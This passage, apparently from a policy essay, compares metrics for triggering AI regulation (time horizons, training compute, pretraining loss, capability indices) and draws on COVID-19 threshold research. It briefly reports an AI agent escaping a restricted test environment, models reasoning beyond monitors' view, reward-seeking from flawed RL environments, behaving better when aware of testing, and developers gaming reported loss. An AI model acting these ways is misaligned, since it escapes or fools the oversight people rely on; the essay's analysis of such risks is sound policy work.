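The defence fails if the error grows with the length of the task. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the chart would understate recent progress. If experts overestimate how long very long tasks take, the chart would overstate recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test the first possibility without data that METR has not released. On the second, Kwa reports a colleague's warning that errors in the estimated times could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

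*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR also understates progress by using the same success rate at every task length. People, too, fail more often as tasks get longer, so a fixed 50% success rate is a higher standard, relative to what people achieve, on long tasks than on short ones. Measured against human performance, horizons grow faster and could reach the human level abruptly. The absurd figure in the title is a warning about how long a horizon can become once a model's success rate stops falling faster than a person's.

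A reliable estimate of past growth also doesn't determine future growth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. All four fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Assuming exponential growth, as is standard, Moss got a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The original paper's estimate of six to seven months is outside that range because progress since 2024 has been faster than the long-run trend. In that paper, Kwa and his colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

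Witkin and Kwa are partly arguing about different uses of the chart. A trigger compares one model's reading with a fixed line, and defending the trend does not make that reading more precise. But the trend does help to convert an error in the reading into months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a reading that is wrong by a factor of two would put the model across the line 3.6 months too early or too late. The whole interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to about 13 months of progress. A government could plan around the first error by starting its preparations a few months sooner, but few safeguards would still work if they came a year late.

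## Choosing among other AI measures: training compute, pretraining loss and combined indices

METR can measure a model's time horizon only once the model exists, and the measurement is least precise for the strongest models. Training compute avoids both problems because a developer can calculate it from the training plan, as exactly for the largest model as for the smallest.

### Training compute

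Engineers commonly estimate training compute by multiplying the parameters a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the tokens in its training data, and then by six. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor can check the estimate using the number and speed of the chips and the length of the training run. Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and more than nine months to reach 10^26.

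*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, lists as one advantage of compute that developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. The cost of the chips also keeps universities and small companies well below any threshold meant for the largest developers.

Lawmakers have mostly set training compute thresholds at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, used 10^26. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold. The EU AI Act uses 10^25, and its duties for models above that level began to apply in August 2025.

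The laws also differ in what they add to pretraining compute. The EU Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, while SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), a stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run. If a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 3 × 10^24 for RL and 2 × 10^24 for synthetic data, the total is above the EU threshold even though the pretraining run alone is below it.

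A bigger problem is that algorithms keep getting more efficient. The law journal article cites research finding that these improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both thresholds. A given amount of compute therefore produces a more capable model each year, whereas in Germany an incidence of 100 meant less illness after vaccination than before.

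By 2026 some of the most capable models fell below the higher compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many far less. They included models that had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thought a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10^26 in a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. A limit on a company's total computing capacity would cover those uses, but it wouldn't identify which model needs attention.

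Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25. If efficiency doubles every nine months, a tenfold cut offsets about two and a half years of progress, after which lawmakers would have to cut it again. The law journal article says the law needs a mechanism for updating the threshold. Like Koessler and colleagues, it would use compute only as a filter, but compute fails even in that role if the threshold misses the most capable models.

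### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pretraining loss reflects efficiency gains that training compute does not, because it measures what the training achieved. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus preferred it to compute, speaking in a personal capacity.

To measure loss, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p(1), p(2) and so on up to p(N), then

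loss = −[ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)] / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as choosing between two equally likely options each time. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, which is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that this left open how to measure the pace. That month Pachocki (2026) argued in *An Alien Mind* that voluntary safety frameworks should become widely mandated "safety bars", enforceable by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. On 22 November he proposed a metric. Developers would adopt common limits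 based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Pachocki argues for using loss because it condenses a broad range of abilities into one number and does not saturate as ordinary benchmarks do. It can also give warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. Developers can measure it before RL begins, so a company could stop before that stage, which may carry more risk.

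Pretraining loss also affects how well a model can be monitored. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI relies heavily on reading this "chain of thought" to catch bad intentions. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki warned that better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning. A model with a lower loss may therefore do more of its thinking where no monitor can read it. A loss limit could help preserve monitoring, which is a more specific purpose than capping general ability and explains why Pachocki tied the limits to monitoring milestones.

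Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November, calling perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and thought later limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin reported that they argued shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and they said the competitive disadvantage was real.

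Pachocki also published OpenAI's measurements, which companies usually keep secret. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

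Loss figures are easier to interpret afterwards than in advance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If so, a government choosing between limits of 0.72 and 0.70 would know that the second allows a better predictor of text, but not which capabilities the first would prevent.

### What loss misses

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most obvious is that developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. 机器之心 reports the OpenAI losses and scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which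 combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but their index scores are 15.5 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the even larger gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) also notes. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

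The last row of the table shows why loss is still worth watching, since GPT-6.2 Astra improved greatly on both measures. Loss and ability have moved together across large changes in pretraining, but loss is a poor guide to differences between models whose pretraining was similar. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the company's progress in that period came from something other than lower loss. A loss limit would therefore have missed almost all of that progress.

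How much could models improve under a loss limit? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a straight-line relationship:

index score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Here c is the yearly gain among models whose base models have the same perplexity, meaning they predict text equally well. It was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). These figures suggest that if a limit had held perplexity constant for two years, the gain would have been about 14 points instead of 27.

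Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and adds that this might even be the right amount of slowing. He cautions that the estimate may not apply to the leading closed models. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move staff and computing power into RL, so progress under a limit could be faster than in his data. GPT-4o and o3 came out less than a year apart, and o3 scored 22 points higher with almost the same loss. But that jump came when training models to reason was new, and it may be hard to repeat on an old base model.

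Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. Developers normally lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, towards the end of pretraining. A company could change how it does this and report a higher loss without weakening the final model after RL. Adding a second training objective or testing on text formatted differently from the training data would have a similar effect. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is otherwise.

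A company loses little by such tricks because customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss. Kaplan argues that to lower a score for the finished model's ability, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. He may overstate the difference, since a company could also test its finished model with poor prompts or weak tools. But outsiders can repeat that test on the product, while few of them have access to the base model.

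### Would a loss limit make AI less safe?

Kaplan expects that companies under a pretraining limit would use smaller, cheaper base models and train them much harder with RL, or would slip ordinary text prediction into the RL stage. He thinks this is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one is flawed, intense training can teach the model to pursue a high score at the expense of what its developers wanted. Anthropic links flawed environments to some of its recent incidents.

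The new evidence in his post comes from four Claude models that went through the same later training. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, though someone who fears strong base models might expect them to behave worse.

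Four models from one company are a small sample, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so its low score may partly reflect better behaviour during tests. The audit doesn't settle Pachocki's concern about hidden reasoning. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked, but responds that the models used as monitors will improve too.

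Pachocki partly shares Kaplan's worry about RL. In *An Alien Mind* he wrote that a model with generally well-intentioned thoughts can learn to bend them if developers train it hard enough on very difficult goals. Both therefore think heavy RL can damage a model's alignment, but they differ over how much danger a stronger base model poses. They also disagree less about metrics than the headlines suggested, because Pachocki's proposed limits used loss "and other measurements" from the start.

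### Two curves on different scales

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company tests on its own text and in its own units. The lower loss of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 (0.237, against the 0.761 that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra) therefore doesn't mean that Fable is the better predictor. OpenAI's text comes from its internal source code, which outsiders cannot see.

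Pretraining loss may be hard to compare even between two models from one company if they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and its total loss is 800, or 0.8 per token. If a new model has the same total loss but divides the passage into 900 tokens, its loss per token is 0.89, even though it predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, they understate the improvement.

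In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis written with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published data on OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss of OpenAI's released models would fall from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate. A government that had set a limit of 0.70 in 2025, based on the trend up to then, would have badly misjudged how soon it would apply.

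The acceleration may be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. He pointed out that newer models train more heavily on code, the kind of text OpenAI used for the test. OpenAI also concedes that its test set is small. Ivanov's estimate barely changed when he measured perplexity on web pages or other text, which is some evidence against the concern about code.

Anthropic's figures provide another check, because the ratio between two slopes does not depend on the units. The loss of its models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, counting an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. That is about 2.4 times as fast, far less than OpenAI's factor of seven. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it suggests that much of OpenAI's sudden improvement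 was specific to OpenAI, perhaps because it had returned to pretraining after a long pause.

机器之心 also reports that METR found no matching acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The relationship between loss and ability therefore isn't stable, and a limit set by converting one into the other would shift over time.

A shared limit would need a common test. An outside body could keep a collection of text that no developer has seen and measure each company's base model on it, using loss per character instead of per token. Ivanov did something similar on a small scale, using only text that appeared after all the models' training data ended and adjusting for differences in tokenization. For closed models, an evaluator would need access that companies have so far given to very few outsiders.

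### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan proposes keeping pretraining loss as an early warning and also tracking the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how far people remain involved. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one candidate for measuring general ability. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, would test internal models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to having such evaluators.

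He connects this to Amodei's proposal for a cooling-off period. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait a number of days before using it for research into more capable AI, so that evaluators have time to examine it. Companies can use a model internally long before they sell it, so a trigger that applied only at release would miss models already in use. In early December 2026 it would have missed three unreleased Anthropic models, the oldest dating from August, and the company was already using the strongest of them internally.

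The proposal covers what loss misses and more closely tracks the harm both companies say they fear, which is AI that improves itself without human oversight. Lorica, too, wants AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring to get at least as much attention as model performance. But several measures can conflict. If loss crosses its limit while research speed barely changes, someone has to decide whether that triggers the policy, and a developer will favour whichever measure lets it continue. Measures of monitoring evasion and research speed are also much newer than loss, so there is less past data for setting their thresholds.

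### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combined indices exist because single benchmarks saturate, as METR's earlier task sets did. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

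Epoch AI gets around saturation with item-response theory, the same exam statistics that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. In its basic form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all three from a large table of results. If s is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One unit more ability gives 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. Each unit adds less to the score as the benchmark saturates, but the index still counts it as one unit.

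Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B make it possible to compare A with C. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method can estimate a model's ability from any subset of the benchmarks and place old and new models on one scale. Epoch can therefore add harder benchmarks as models approach top scores on older ones.

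The index values have no natural zero, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. An index of 150 therefore doesn't mean twice the ability of 75, and a gain of ten points may have very different practical consequences at different levels. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so a new benchmark can change the index values of models that were never tested on it. A law with a threshold of 180 would have to specify a version of the index.

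A rule based on a combined index would also have to specify whose index it uses. Anthropic adapted Epoch's method, using results from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the notes *Epoch AI*, few results link the internal and public tests, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Scores also depend on test conditions. For its December comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one, so the three-point lead of Fable 5.2 (179.4) over GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4) may mean little.

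The index is fairly precise compared with a time horizon. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0 with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov cites an Epoch estimate that the frontier gains 16.6 points a year, so the interval spans about five months of progress, while the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon spans 13 months.

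Averaging hides how a model's abilities differ between subjects. Suppose two benchmarks have equal difficulty and sharpness, but one tests breaking into computer systems and the other tests legal reasoning. A model that scores 88% on the first and 50% on the second gets the same index as a model that scores 69% on both. The first model is clearly more dangerous to a government worried about cyberattacks, but a trigger based on the index would treat them alike. A company could also bring a model under the threshold by neglecting legal reasoning, without making it worse at breaking into computers.

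A combined index can also average benchmarks that share a flaw. Most benchmarks, like METR's tasks, have answers that a program can check. Adding more of this type would make the score more precise but leave it biased towards work that can be checked automatically.

The same flaw complicates the evidence on acceleration. Epoch found that the best index score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the pace changing in April 2024, and dated a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four metrics. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The agreement is reassuring, but the index and the time horizon both favour automatically checked work, so they aren't fully independent.

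The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, by contrast, hardly changed until February 2026. Someone tracking only loss would have missed the jump from reasoning models, which was visible in both the index and the time horizon. But those two measures require a finished model and hard enough tests, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The four metrics become available at different stages of a model's development, so a regulator can use an early one to decide when to prepare for a later one.

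| Measure | What it measures | When it is available | Who can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Before training, from the plan | An auditor with hardware and training records | Better algorithms; different ways of counting later stages |
| Pretraining loss | Error in predicting unseen text | During pretraining, before RL | An auditor with access to the base model and a common test | Gains from RL; differences in test text and units |
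| Combined index | General ability across many benchmarks | After training and testing | Anyone with access to the model, for public benchmarks | Unusual strength in one dangerous field; work that is hard to mark |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in human time, at a chosen success rate | After training and at least one to two weeks of testing | An evaluator with the model, private tasks and human times | Differences between types of work; precise readings for the strongest models |

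## Setting the threshold: false alarms, missed crossings and lead time

A threshold on any of these metrics can fail by triggering when the danger is absent (a false alarm) or by not triggering when the danger is present (a missed crossing). Lowering the threshold usually means fewer missed crossings and more false alarms. It also lengthens the lead time, which is the time between the trigger and the harm it should prevent. German leaders negotiated most of their case thresholds, but several research groups calculated thresholds from a stated objective, in a way that others could check.

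### On at 100, off at 50

A week before Britain's first lockdown, a team at Imperial College London published the simulations that did most to bring it about, in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team tested a policy of adaptive triggering, in which social distancing and school closures would begin once Britain had more than 100 new COVID-19 patients in intensive care in a week, and end once the weekly number fell below 50. They chose intensive care because testing was most complete for the sickest patients. In their illustration, the restrictions were in force about two thirds of the time.

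They then varied the "on" level. These are their results if each infected person would infect 2.4 others without any measures, and if restrictions end at a quarter of the "on" level:

| "On" level (weekly intensive-care cases) | Deaths over two years | Peak intensive-care beds | Share of time under distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
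| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

Raising the "on" level from 60 to 400 more than quadrupled deaths and reduced the share of time under restrictions by only seven percentage points. With the "on" level at 400, ending restrictions at 300 instead of 100 raised deaths from 39,000 to 51,000 without changing the share of time under restrictions. *Timing and Triggering of NPIs*, an Imperial paper for the government's scientific advisers, adds that low triggers also remain more effective if the virus turns out to be less severe, because a given number of intensive-care patients then corresponds to more infections.

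The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How long should a lockdown-relaxation cycle last?*, worked out why low levels cost so little. Suppose infections grow at a steady rate λ without restrictions and shrink at a steady rate μ with them. If T is the "on" level and S the "off" level, then

time without restrictions = ln(T/S) / λ

time with restrictions = ln(T/S) / μ

share of time with restrictions = λ / (λ + μ)

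The share of time a country spends under restrictions doesn't depend on T or S. If infections grow twice as fast as they shrink, that share is two thirds, whether the country imposes restrictions at 100 and lifts them at 50 or uses 1,000 and 500. Halving both levels therefore halves infections without adding time under restrictions.

The levels should also be close together. Over a full cycle, the average infection rate is

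average = (T − S) / ln(T/S)

which is about 72 for levels of 100 and 50. Keeping S at 50 and lowering T to 60 brings the average down to about 55. Taken literally, the formula favours two days of lockdown followed by one day of freedom over six weeks followed by three. Gowers distrusted that result, because a real epidemic doesn't switch from growth to decline overnight. He concluded that cycles should be as short as possible, provided they leave enough time for growth and decline to take hold.

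Ferguson and colleagues expected new restrictions to take two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers. If infections double every five days, weekly intensive-care cases grow 7- to 18-fold in that time, so restrictions triggered at 100 cases a week would not keep cases near 100. Friston and Costello (2021), in *A measured approach to zero covid*, argued that on/off control needs real-time estimates of new infections, which neither R nor hospital admissions can provide. Scientific American's *The New Science of Lockdowns* argued for short lockdowns on a fixed timetable, which need no measurements and so cannot be triggered by bad data. But a timetable would also close a city that had almost no infections.

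Gowers did not support adaptive triggering himself. In his model, higher trigger levels would add illness without shortening the lockdowns. But at very low levels, a government imposes lockdowns that do far more damage than the virus is doing at the time, which looks disproportionate. He took this as an argument for testing people and quarantining their contacts instead, which should control infections with much less damage when they are that rare.

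### Austin's admission thresholds

In spring 2020, the mayor of Austin, Texas, and the head of the county government asked for a calculation of this kind. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) sought the fewest days of lockdown that would keep the chance of exceeding hospital capacity at or below 1%. They chose daily hospital admissions as their metric rather than case counts or deaths.

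In their model of the city, lockdown cut transmission by 90%, and the measures that remained after it was relaxed still cut transmission by 40%. They simulated 300 epidemics with random variation and searched for the thresholds that met the objective. The best rule imposed a lockdown when the seven-day average of daily admissions exceeded 80, with the threshold rising to 215 from October 2020. The lockdown could end only when the average fell back below the threshold and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60% of the available beds. Under this rule, the city could expect 135 days of lockdown by September 2021.

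A lower threshold of 50 would also have protected the hospitals, but it would have required more than 150 extra days of lockdown. This seems to contradict Gowers, but in his model the time in lockdown is fixed whatever the threshold, because nobody becomes immune. In Austin's model, about 79% of residents would have had the virus by October 2021, and a higher threshold shortened the lockdowns partly by letting more people catch it sooner. The plan had nearly 3,000 expected deaths, compared with about 80 under continuous lockdown. Duque and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed it to minimise deaths. A threshold of 80 best met the city's goal, but a city that gave more weight to deaths would have needed a lower one.

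Duque and colleagues' thresholds also depended on the assumption that Austin would reduce transmission to high-risk people by 95%, which could not be confirmed from admissions data. With a reduction of only 80%, the best thresholds fell to 30 and then 110, expected time in lockdown rose to about 350 days, and deaths more than doubled.

The city wanted intermediate steps between lockdown and relaxation. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures*, describe how they extended the method to four stages: blue, yellow, orange and red. They treated a day in each stage as ten times as costly as a day in the one below, and required at least a 95% chance that COVID-19 patients would fit into the city's 331 intensive-care beds. The best thresholds were 10, 20 and 120 daily admissions. They chose them on one set of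 300 simulations and tested them on another, alongside four alternatives:

| Rule | Median days in red | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, optimised for intensive care | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, optimised for intensive care | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, optimised for all hospital beds | 0 | 20% |
| French thresholds (share of intensive-care beds occupied) | 39 | 38% |
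| Harvard thresholds (new cases) | 42 | 0% |

The French thresholds did worse than the optimised rule on both counts. Intensive-care beds fill up late, so a trigger based on them lets an epidemic grow until a long lockdown is necessary, and that lockdown may still come too late. Under the Harvard thresholds the hospitals never overflowed, but the city spent three times as long in red as under the optimised rule. The comparison favours Yang and colleagues' rule because they scored every rule in their own model and on the objective they had optimised for. The French and Harvard designers were not trying to minimise red days in Austin.

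The extra stages helped a great deal. Gowers had concluded that a government needs only two sets of measures, one for relaxation and one for lockdown, but he also thought the best pair might let infections grow slowly under one and shrink slowly under the other. The two-stage rule had only yellow and red. Adding orange gave the city a way to slow growth before it needed the most expensive measures.

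In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers recalculated the orange and red thresholds and found that both should be lower. Because city leaders feared losing public trust, they did not announce the change until admissions began to rise. They moved the city to red on 23 December, and the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January. The red stage lasted 48 days, whereas 16 days had been near the top of the range in the simulations, though those assumed 331 beds.

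By March 2021 Austin's main county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. Texan counties differ in age, income and much else, so this is weak evidence that the thresholds saved lives. The narrow escape in January is better evidence that updating them mattered, since the old red threshold would have been triggered later, with 131 fewer beds to spare. However, the city kept the new thresholds quiet, so businesses were planning around numbers it no longer intended to use.

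Officials could also consult forecasts. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* describes a companion model that combined admissions with phone location data to project hospital demand three weeks ahead.

### Victoria's reopening thresholds

The Australian state of Victoria used simulations to decide when to lift restrictions. In September 2020 Melbourne was in a strict lockdown, and the government wanted to avoid another. Modellers at the University of Melbourne simulated reopening at different case levels and found that reopening at about 25 new cases a day carried a better-than-even chance of another lockdown before Christmas. For the main step of its reopening plan, the government therefore required a statewide 14-day average of fewer than five cases a day, along with a limit on cases of unknown origin.

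Shops and restaurants in Melbourne reopened in late October, and Victoria then went about two months without a locally acquired case. This fits Gowers's argument for very low levels, because contact tracers could deal with each of the few infections. Victoria's success also depended on closed borders. Austin, surrounded by widespread infection, could not have held such a level for long.

*COVID-19 Models, Scenarios and Triggers*, a rapid review by Alberta Health Services in Canada, found that none of the approaches to setting thresholds it examined had strong evidence behind it or was clearly better than the others, though it described basing thresholds on hospital demand as intuitively logical.

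### Testing thresholds against later deaths

Simulation shows how a threshold would perform if the model is right. A more demanding test compares a threshold's warnings with what happened afterwards. In 2022 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began classifying every county as low, medium or high risk. A county with fewer than 200 weekly cases per 100,000 residents was at high risk if it had at least 20 weekly admissions per 100,000 or if COVID-19 patients filled at least 15% of its hospital beds. For counties with 200 or more cases, these thresholds fell to 10 admissions or 10% of beds.

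Sensitivity and specificity measure how well such a rule predicts. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the rule flags, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it does not flag. Suppose 20 of 100 counties will soon have high mortality. A rule that flags 16 of them and also flags 8 of the 80 safe counties has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a third of its 24 warnings are false alarms. If only one county in 100 were going to have high mortality, more than nine in ten warnings from the same rule would be false. False alarms could also be common with AI, because dangerous models may be rare among those that regulators test.

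Joshua Salomon and Alyssa Bilinski evaluated the CDC's categories, called Community Levels, soon after they appeared. One problem was that the CDC had not chosen the thresholds to match any particular future death rate, so it was hard to know what "high" meant. In a second study, *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic* (2023), Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield compared the levels with other rules by testing whether each could predict, three weeks ahead, that a state would have more than one COVID-19 death per 100,000 residents in a week. They chose three weeks because public health measures take about that long to affect deaths.

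Researchers selected the best fixed thresholds using data from April to December 2021, then tested them on the first nine months of 2022. At state level, the accuracy of fixed thresholds on cases, admissions or occupied beds fell from 83–87% in the first period to 45–68% in the second. A threshold of five weekly admissions per 100,000 was more than 90% accurate in three of the quarters studied, but less than 50% accurate in the middle of 2022, when immunity and the Omicron variant had made admissions a weaker predictor of deaths.

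Bilinski and colleagues instead re-estimated the threshold every week. They fitted a statistical model to the most recent weeks for which later deaths were already known, and used it to calculate each state's chance of high mortality three weeks ahead. These adaptive rules were 86–89% accurate in the first period and 77–83% in the second, when the best beat the Community Levels by 12 percentage points. A version that used only admissions and current deaths did as well as versions that used more data.

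A rule can be highly accurate without distinguishing high-mortality weeks from others. In the last quarter of 2021, 94% of state-weeks, weighted by population, had high mortality. A rule that declared every state at high risk every week would therefore have been 94% accurate, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Bilinski and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the adaptive rule could match or beat the fixed ones on sensitivity and specificity together, for at least one way of weighing missed crossings against false alarms.

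In simulations, re-estimation did not help when the link between admissions and deaths stayed constant, and it did worse than a fixed threshold when waves were extremely sharp. It also relies on deaths, which come late, so Bilinski and colleagues compare it to a fire alarm because it signals a surge after the surge has begun. If an unusually lethal variant appeared abroad, they would want governments to act before the local data changed.

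AI regulators would find the method hard to copy. Bilinski and colleagues could learn from thousands of observations of deaths, but regulators have no series of AI catastrophes to learn from and shouldn't wait for one. They could instead re-estimate a threshold against outcomes that can be measured sooner, such as how much a model speeds up research in a randomised trial. If a time horizon of 40 hours corresponded to a doubling of research speed one year and a smaller gain the next, regulators could adjust the threshold.

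### What each mistake costs

The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose p is the chance that the danger is present, and a missed crossing costs w times as much as a false alarm. Acting risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of 1 − p. Not acting risks a missed crossing, with an expected cost of p × w. Acting is therefore better when

p > 1 / (1 + w)

Bilinski and colleagues tried three values of w. If a false alarm and a missed crossing are equally bad, a government should act once the chance of a crossing exceeds one half. That cutoff rises to two thirds if a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed crossing, which they call "don't cry wolf", and falls to one third if a missed crossing is twice as bad as a false alarm ("better safe than sorry").

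A severe danger does not always justify a low cutoff, because w includes only the harm that acting would prevent. Suppose a disaster would cause 100 units of damage, and safeguards cost 2 units whether or not they prove necessary. If they prevent a tenth of the damage, w is (10 − 2)/2 = 4 and the cutoff is 20%. If they prevent half of it, w is 24 and the cutoff is 4%. Anyone who proposes a very low cutoff therefore needs to show that the safeguards would prevent enough damage to justify it.

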